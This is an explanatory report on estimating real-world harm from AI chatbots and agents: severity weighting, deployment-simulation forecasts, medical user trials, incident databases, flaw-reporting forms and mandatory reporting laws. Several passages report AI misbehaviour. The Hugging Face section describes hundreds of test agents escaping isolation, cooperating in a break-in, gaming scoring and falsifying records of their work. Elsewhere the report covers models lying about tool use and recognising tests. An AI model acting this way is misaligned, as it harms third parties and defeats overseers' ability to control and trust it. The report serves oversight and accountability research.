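Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those have a principled basis for their levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a company's usage policy. The other 22 use the builders' judgement or an AI model's labels, or have no stated basis.

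Averaging scores on a severity scale can mislead, even if the scale's levels are sensible, because the average can hide a few deaths among many mild upsets. Other fields have put a lot of work into severity scales, such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale in trauma medicine and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System in computer security.

Yu and colleagues tried to do better in a small benchmark on American teenagers' mental health. They started from a clinical severity scale of 0 to 3 and asked experts how much each level should count. The experts gave weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so a level 3 problem counts ten times as much as a level 1 problem. Yu and colleagues then estimated how many conversations each chatbot has with teenagers about suicide attempts that caused an injury, and multiplied that number by the severity weight and by how far the chatbot's replies fell short of good care.

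By this measure, the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, even though 12.5% of each model's replies fell below the standard for "good". The difference comes mainly from popularity, because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. Dividing the published totals by the number of conversations reverses the order, giving a score of about 0.34 per conversation for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5. The total can help a regulator decide where an improvement would reach the most teenagers, but it would badly mislead a parent choosing a chatbot.

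Yu and colleagues make clear that these figures are a demonstration. They had to assume how often teenagers ask for such advice, and their AI scorer agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 replies. The number of conversations they give for Google's Gemini doesn't match the share of use they state for it.

In their most complete chain of estimates, Yu and colleagues work out what a medium-sized platform might have to pay for copyright violations. The platform gets about 3.65 million requests a year, and 1% of them use known tricks for getting round safeguards. In a benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of such requests for copyrighted material, which implies 219 failures a year. If 0.2% of failures lead to a lawsuit, there would be 0.44 lawsuits a year. At $31,591 each, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000 because they want only the order of magnitude.

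Several of these inputs are very rough. Nobody knows what share of the tricks are aimed at copyrighted text, so the calculation includes all of them. The chance of a lawsuit is estimated by dividing the number of American copyright cases by the number of takedown notices sent to websites, and those notices have little to do with chatbots.

Severity affects the estimate even more. Typical court awards in the data ranged from $345 to $2.9 million, which puts the annual cost anywhere from about $150 to $1.3 million. The $31,591 figure is also the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to rare, enormous awards. An expected cost requires the ordinary average. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, that average is about $400,000, and the expected cost rises to nearly $180,000 a year. Estimates of deaths or injuries can go wrong in the same way, because a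 few terrible outcomes may account for most of the harm.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer doesn't have to estimate prevalence from public chats, because it has its own logs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI used them to forecast misbehaviour:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
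2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have an AI scorer count the replies that show each known kind. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same scorer on real conversations and compare.

The forecast already combines the frequency of risky requests with the model's failure rate on them. The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about using a tool.

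Among behaviours whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one release to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 of 13 (54%).

This result is promising, but developers couldn't expect forecasts to be right 92% of the time, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation was right 20 times (74%) and the hard prompts 16 times (59%). The 13 cases are also a very small sample. The two methods differed on only five of them, and in three of those five the hard prompts had produced no extremist content from either model, which counted as a wrong prediction.

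Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
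|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers traced most of the error to differences between the simulated software and the real product. They estimate that, with a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the likely cause, though only another forecast can confirm that.

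A simulation can't let an unreleased agent delete real files or send real emails, so the researchers tried having another AI model invent the tools' responses. When that model had the original conversation, the matching code and examples of past tool responses, an AI judge comparing simulated and real work mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those materials, the figure was 11.6%.

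Using real conversations also makes it much harder for a model to recognise a test. An AI detector classified at least 98.9% of the material from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April 2026. The main results use the April forecasts, which the researchers completed after the release but before looking at the outcomes. After looking, they corrected two errors, and both corrections made the simulation's results less impressive.

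A forecast like this predicts what an AI scorer will flag. If the scorer misses a kind of emotional manipulation both before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate. The sample also excludes temporary chats, business accounts and people who don't let OpenAI train on their data. Somebody in a crisis may well prefer a temporary chat, so the true rates for self-harm and emotional dependence could be quite different from those in the sample.

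Simulated conversations are likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For risks involving biological weapons or a loss of control over AI, developers still need tests that deliberately look for the worst case.

### What outsiders can do with public chats

Outsiders without access to a company's private logs can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tested this by having three GPT-5 models write the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The results correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 63.9% of the time, somewhat better than a coin toss. The predicted rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's own recent data. If a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 is wrong by a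 factor of 2.44, the true rate is either about 4 or about 24.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and the scorers relied on it to detect deception. Without it, the average error for misaligned actions such as lying about tools rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the increase may be due to chance.

An outside evaluator could therefore use public chats to identify which failures are likely to be common and to compare several companies' models on the same conversations. Using them to certify that a failure rate is below some limit would be unwise. WildChat's conversations are also a few years old and come from people using ChatGPT, so they may work less well for other companies' models. OpenAI could check its forecasts against real use, but an outsider can't do that unless a developer publishes its own failure rates.

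### When a person has to use the answer

All these methods assess what the model writes, but harm depends on what people do after reading it, and the only good way to find that out is to study them.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did this with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant imagined having a set of symptoms described to them in writing, then had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed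 the relevant conditions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The models alone missed the relevant conditions about 5% of the time, while people using the models missed those conditions more than 65% of the time. An evaluator who used the first figure to estimate real-world harm would underestimate the rate of this kind of failure at least 13-fold.

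The information got lost at two points. People often left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user first gave only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the user never supplied the rest. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Users then often failed to pick the right suggestion from the list, which is understandable, since only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

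The comparison with the control group matters most for estimating harm, which should include only injuries that people would otherwise have avoided. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose what to do, which decides whether somebody gets to hospital in time. So the trial is strong evidence that the models' medical knowledge didn't reach the users, and much weaker evidence that using a chatbot would have left them worse off.

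Tests without real users didn't predict these results. The models usually passed multiple-choice questions from medical exams on the same conditions, and in several cases they scored above 80% where real users succeeded less than 20% of the time. When the researchers had an AI model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they had difficulty with different scenarios. Many other tests also use an AI model to play the user, including Kirgis and colleagues' study of delusions, and they may misjudge how real users fare in the same way.

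The trial's participants weren't ill, and people who are frightened or in pain may behave differently. The data are also from autumn 2024, and current models may be much better at asking about missing symptoms, so the 34.5% figure isn't a reliable estimate for a chatbot released in 2026. The finding that exam scores and simulated patients did not predict what people would do is more likely to hold, though it needs retesting with newer models.

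Some trials have had more encouraging results. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those who could use an AI model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those who couldn't. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

The two trials' results are compatible. Ranji explains in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that models do well when they get an organised summary of a case. Clinicians learn to write such summaries. Medical students know which details matter and can tell a plausible diagnosis from a poor one. Most patients can do neither, so a hospital shouldn't use a trial with trained staff to predict how well a chatbot will serve the public.

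### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation gap" for the difference between how systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in real use. It gives three reasons for the gap: many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to, scores don't reliably predict behaviour in real use, and testers can't anticipate every way a system might fail. The term has caught on among people who work on policy. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends testing throughout a system's life.

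Bengio and colleagues argue that benchmark scores don't predict real behaviour, citing an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. The experiment is good evidence that standard benchmarks can miss a serious problem, but it doesn't show that only real use could have revealed it, because the researchers found it with a different test.

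Their other example is much weaker. They write that models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses "across more than 300,000 real interactions" in a medical setting. *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025) describes the underlying study, which Hippocratic AI ran on its own telephone agent for patients. More than 6,000 American nurses and doctors evaluated 307,038 calls. Over four versions of the agent, the share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% to 99.38%, and concerns about severe harm fell to 0.00%. The summary of the study doesn't compare these results with benchmark scores, so we can't tell from it whether those scores would have predicted the errors.

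The callers may not have been patients. Hippocratic AI's *Clinical Research* page refers to "real patient calls", but a later paper on the company's agent, *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), places what seems to be the same evaluation before real-world deployment. Bean and colleagues' trial, which compared benchmark scores and human results directly, provides much better support for an evaluation gap.

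### Whether a bad answer injures anyone

The chance that a failure injures someone is the hardest to estimate, and few researchers try. In mental health, *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a review which found that 50% of studies of older, rule-based chatbots tested whether patients got better, but only 16% of studies of chatbots built on large language models did. Another review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that research on trust in chatbots' medical advice relied largely on what people said they would do.

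*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which experts and non-experts both judged only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers to be correct. The experimenters didn't count missed diagnoses or delayed treatment, so their result shows that the answers could mislead people but doesn't show whether anyone was harmed.

Medicine has long had a way to study injuries without exposing many people to danger. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) points to clinical trials, which proceed in stages and begin with tests that involve no patients. Bean and colleagues recommend similar stages for chatbots, with more realistic trials only after a model has done well with people in invented scenarios.

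In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tool with real patients. They enrolled 9,691 people at 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the care. They randomly gave about half of the 103 officers the tool, which read their notes during a consultation and warned them about possible mistakes.

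Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but the true effect could range from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The tool clearly improved the officers' notes, including their diagnoses and treatment plans, but there was no measurable benefit for patients. Had the researchers measured only the quality of the notes, they would have judged the tool a success.

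The trial also provides some evidence about bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs from consultations where it had raised its most serious alert, and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Six patients in the trial died and 27 went into hospital, but independent reviewers didn't attribute any of these events to the tool.

Finding no serious injuries among 4,693 patients doesn't mean that bad advice from a chatbot is nearly harmless. In this trial, clinicians decided whether to follow the AI's advice, and they followed it fully in only 19.5% of the reviewed cases. Someone using a chatbot alone at home has no clinician to check its advice. Even for this tool, the result is compatible with a true serious injury rate of up to about 1 in 1,600. The researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths or hospital stays,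 and they decided not to extend the trial.

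## Finding harms after release that tests missed

The Kenyan trial was too small to measure rare injuries. A popular chatbot has far more users than any trial has patients, but nobody tracks what happens to those users, so evidence of harm after release depends on what people happen to notice, record and report.

| Source | What it catches | What it misses | Why the count isn't a rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
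| Incident databases | Dramatic public events at many companies | Private, gradual or unreported harm | It rises with use and press attention |
| User complaints | Problems that users notice and mind | Errors that users believe | Several people may report one event, and most report nothing |
| Researchers' flaw reports | Repeatable failures, with evidence | Harms that develop only in long or unusual use | It depends on who looked, and for what |
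| Usage logs | Failures too common or too private for the news | What happened to the person afterwards | They can give a rate, but only of what the company's software flags |
| Mandatory reports | Serious events that a company knows about | Events it didn't detect or that fall below the legal threshold | It changes with the law and with the effort put into detection |

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, separates three things that a count mixes together:

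reports = uses × harm per use × chance that someone reports it

If reports of harm triple, the product may have become more dangerous, more popular or more newsworthy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a further bias in companies' own disclosures. A company that spends more on detecting harms finds more to disclose, so a careful company can look worse than a careless one.

### Two databases, two very different totals

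The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, records harms and near misses, mostly from news reports. Its newest entry in mid-November 2026 was number 1,828. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards in early December.

The second total is more than ten times the first mainly because the two projects collect and count differently. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else. The OECD doesn't verify the stories. The entries for 1 December included a forecast that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre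 into orbit. The number of new entries is also unclear, because the methodology page gives both about 10 and about 30 a day.

People choose what goes into the AI Incident Database, which creates a different bias. The database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million inhabitants. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of AI-generated election videos there led him to search the local press and work backwards. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Without his search, hardly anyone outside Kosovo would have known about these cases, but the search also makes Kosovo look unusually dangerous.

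Both projects inherit the biases of the press. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that news coverage favours emotive stories and deaths over technical failures. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the American securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both companies have enormous numbers of users, so these counts are weak evidence of whose products are safer.

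### From a count to a rate

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots fail in American conversations about suicide or self-harm. They counted a failure when a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or didn't discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Separate cases in the OECD monitor, after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
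| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated failures | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated failure rate | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, failures per conversation fell, but use grew so fast that the total number of failures still rose by about two thirds. Someone who read only the databases would instead conclude that chatbots had become several times more dangerous.

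The estimates rely heavily on OpenAI's published figures. The company reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied this share to every chatbot. They took the failure rates from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations about self-harm. Ordinary conversations on the subject are probably easier to handle, so the estimate of 4 million failures may be far too high. The researchers calculate a 59% probability that the failure rate fell while use grew, a 10% probability that the rate rose, and a 32% probability that the data are inconclusive.

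Even so, this is a much better use of incident data than counting entries. It also shows that outsiders need developers to provide the number of risky conversations and the share that went wrong. Mengesha and colleagues found no such figures from Google for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot.

### Filing a flaw report

Researchers can report a failure before it hurts someone and reaches the news, but they may not know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting systems.

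FLARE-AI is their attempt at a common form. Suppose a teacher finds that a homework chatbot stops suggesting any source of help once a conversation about self-harm gets long. Her report might contain the following:

| Part of the form | Her entry |
|---|---|
| Has it already caused harm? | No |
| Could someone with bad intent use it? | No |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No |
| System | Name of the app, model version, phone app, used in Britain |
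| Description | After about 40 messages, the chatbot no longer mentions a crisis line |
| Possible impact | Psychological and physical harm to children |
| Evidence | Saved conversations; the failure appeared in 6 of 10 replays |
| Policy broken | The company's rules on self-harm |
| Plans to publish | Yes, within 30 days |

Her first two answers determine which questions follow, and in this case they make it a hazard report. If she answered yes to the third question, the form would stop and direct her to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Only six fields are required. The others help the company find the fault, since the same model may behave differently in an app, on a website and through a developer interface.

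At the last step she can download the report, send it, or both. The site keeps no copy. It suggests recipients based on her answers, and she can choose from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinating bodies and incident databases. If she suspects that other chatbots have the same flaw, she can send the report to all their developers at once. This is the form's most useful feature, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. But the form doesn't show which other products are affected, so someone still has to test them.

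FLARE-AI doesn't publish the report or set a deadline for publication. The teacher states whether, when and where she intends to publish, which helps the recipients decide how urgently to act. Only two of the 12 existing systems collect this information.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design the reporting form, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports. This is promising, but nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

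### What software security has that AI lacks

In software security, this kind of reporting has developed over three decades. The finder usually tells the company privately, the company prepares a fix, and then the details become public. The flaw can get an entry in a shared catalogue, with a standard identifier and a severity score. When a flaw affects several companies, a body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can coordinate their response. American civilian agencies must have a policy for receiving such reports, and EU law requires similar arrangements from software manufacturers. Longpre and colleagues cite research that found disclosure made companies release fixes much sooner.

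AI developers could copy the catalogue, the coordinator and the agreed dates, but fixing a flaw is harder in a model than in ordinary software. A software company can often list the affected versions and remove the bug. A model's failures are probabilistic, so an update may only make one rarer. The developer may also change a hosted model without showing users a version number, and then nobody outside the company can reproduce the original failure. A developer that announces a fix should therefore report the failure rate on the same conversations before and after the update.

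### The break-in at Hugging Face

Flaw reports and complaints depend on somebody outside the developer noticing a problem with a product in use. But a developer's own tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some left the test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

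According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later reported that login details on four other platforms had also been compromised.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It found that its models had earlier broken into three other companies because a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Freedman and Hadfield, who want Congress to license outside verifiers, argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. This argument is more convincing for Anthropic than for OpenAI, whose victim had noticed the attack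 and gone to the authorities. Anthropic's case also shows that break-ins can go unnoticed in a company's logs until somebody has a reason to look.

### Six days of investigation

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. Charnock and colleagues count this as the second embedded assessment of a frontier developer. The team spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

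| What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|
| More than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged | Direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure |
| About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning | The ability to put questions to the main model involved |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Records of related events outside the agreed dates |
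| About $400,000 worth of free computing | Enough time to read most of the material themselves |

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier misbehaviour during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreed questions covered which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did and why, whether they cooperated or hid their actions, and whether the benchmark contributed. The investigators couldn't examine OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

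They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but took part anyway. Some of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test would be scored, although early accounts said they were stealing the answers. Agents also tried to falsify records of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

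For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search, including some the investigators already had. Agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, it would have had a much weaker basis.

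Another weakness of the analysis is that the three analysts had far too much text to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Copies of the same model had joined the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the analysts.

OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, though METR reported that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected judgement calls during drafting, but it stands by its findings. The findings are good evidence of what the agents did in one week, but Hugging Face can't use them to judge whether the same thing could happen again. OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's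 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and METR had not seen it beforehand.

### What companies have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act both require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents.

| | SB 53 | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Providers of models with "systemic risk" |
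| What they report | Tampering with or theft of a model that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
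| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days |

The same event would count differently under the two laws. No injuries were reported at Hugging Face, so in California the break-in would probably count only as deception of the developer, and lawyers could argue about whether it materially raised catastrophic risk. A teenager's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would probably fall outside SB 53. The European definition includes deaths that an AI system indirectly led to, but somebody would have to establish the connection.

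Mandatory reports could supply details that news stories lack. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, whereas a draft of the EU's code of practice asked companies for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither law requires the authorities to publish individual reports. Evaluators may therefore never see the evidence that would be most useful for writing better tests.

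### Turning a known harm into a test

Even a well-documented incident can be hard to turn into a test. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. The main failure was a technical fault or the model's own behaviour in only 196 of them, misuse in 297, and how people had designed, deployed or governed the product in 779. In one case, a school's detection system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. A test of the software could measure such errors, but the danger came from sending armed police before anyone had checked.

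These categories understate what tests could find. For example, Jiao and colleagues classify the Snapchat chatbot case under deployment. The chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, which an evaluator with a teenager's account could easily have caught before release. Agreement among the researchers on the type of failure was also only moderate, and they call those findings provisional.

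Another of their cases is the death of a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to a companion chatbot on Character.AI. Such a relationship can become dangerous without any single reply breaking a rule, so a benchmark that marks replies one at a time could miss the danger. A test based on the case would need long conversations spread over several simulated days, in which the user gradually withdraws from other people. Clinicians would vary the user's age, problems and wording, so that a developer couldn't pass by training the chatbot to recognise this one case. They would mark each conversation as a whole, checking whether the chatbot encouraged the withdrawal and whether it brought in human help. The test should also include lonely users who are in no danger, to catch a chatbot that treats every sad message as an emergency.

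The evaluator should first run the test on the version involved in the original incident, if it still exists. If that version passes, the test has probably missed what went wrong.

The Hugging Face incident suggests a different test, in which agents get impossible tasks in a sealed environment and pass if they report that they are stuck. The test would have to include large groups of agents, since hundreds cooperated in the attack and a single agent might have given up.

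Developers can improve quickly on a test built around a known harm. In OpenAI's test of challenging conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that met the company's standard rose from roughly 40% for the default model in early 2025 to about 92% by October. OpenAI trained the models and also wrote and ran the test, so this is not an independent measurement.

To learn whether such a gain reduces harm, someone first has to check whether failures also become rarer in real conversations, using the same scorer before and after the update. Mengesha and colleagues assume that the test's failure rates hold in real use, so their estimates can't confirm that failures became rarer there.

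The next step is to measure how the new version affects users. A company could give it to a random half of consenting users a few weeks early, then compare how many in each group contacted a crisis service or told a relative how they felt. Suicides would be too rare to compare in a trial of ordinary size. Researchers would also have to follow users who stopped using the chatbot, since a safer product prevents little harm if the people most at risk leave it for a more permissive one.

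## What developers do with outside findings

An outside finding protects nobody until the developer acts on it. How the evaluator wrote up the finding partly determines whether anyone can later tell if the developer acted.

### Findings that a company can be held to

If an evaluator reports that a homework chatbot "handles distress badly", the developer can reply that it takes safety seriously and is always improving, and nobody could prove it wrong. A better report would state that on 3 November the British phone app failed to name any source of help in 24 of 200 long conversations (12%, with a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points). It would explain how clinicians wrote and marked the conversations, attach the transcripts, and disclose that the evaluator couldn't test children's accounts. It would also specify what would count as a fix, such as no failures in 300 new conversations, which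 would put the failure rate below about 1%.

Kalkar and colleagues want every verification record to list the version tested, the permitted and excluded uses, the people affected, and anything the evaluator left out. The finding then applies only within those limits, and someone has to review it when the developer updates the model. This approach is scientifically sound, but a developer that releases a new version every few months can use it to dismiss almost any finding as out of date. Defining in advance what counts as a fix helps, because the evaluator can then run the same check on the new version.

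STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, lists what to report about benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The list includes the threat the test is relevant to, how the evaluators wrote and scored the items, how they drew out the model's full ability, how uncertain the results are, and how well human experts did. The criteria on interpretation are the most useful for accountability. They cover what results would have changed the company's conclusion, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant.

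Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, but no report met nearly as many for a single test. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

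Some of the omissions could change a reader's view of the risk. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others. The o3 report gave both o3 and its predecessor, o1, a score of 59% on a virology test where the model picks one correct answer. When the test's builders asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The builders published this recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have known about it, but a reader of the report would have missed the improvement.

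No report gave an example question, full details of how the testers prompted the model, or specific conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion. A forum post, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, makes the same complaint about OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI didn't explain which results led it to that view or which would have changed its mind. Without that information, an outsider who finds a higher score can't show that the company should act differently.

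These three reports are all from spring 2025 and cover one kind of risk. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed, but *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a much broader audit of 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, still found systematic gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) suggests adding the missing background to the reports companies already publish, which would take less work than creating a new kind of document.

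### How often companies respond in public

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to find out whether developers act on outsiders' findings. The team collected evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings.

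| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings, based on evidence, about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
| Significant findings with no specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86%) |

Each of the 211 findings also had to involve something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. This makes it hard for a company to dismiss the findings as trivial. The requirement probably also excludes many everyday harms, because those frameworks mostly cover weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. The 86% is therefore weak evidence of how companies respond when, for example, a charity reports that a chatbot gives wrong tax advice.

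The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 significant findings met this strict definition. The researchers also found effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

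The study can't show whether companies ignored the other 86% of warnings. A developer may fix a flaw quietly to avoid alerting attackers, announce a fix without crediting whoever found the problem, or have good reasons to think the finding is mistaken. If developers had quietly fixed half of those 154 findings, the share of significant findings that led to a fix would be 57% instead of 14%.

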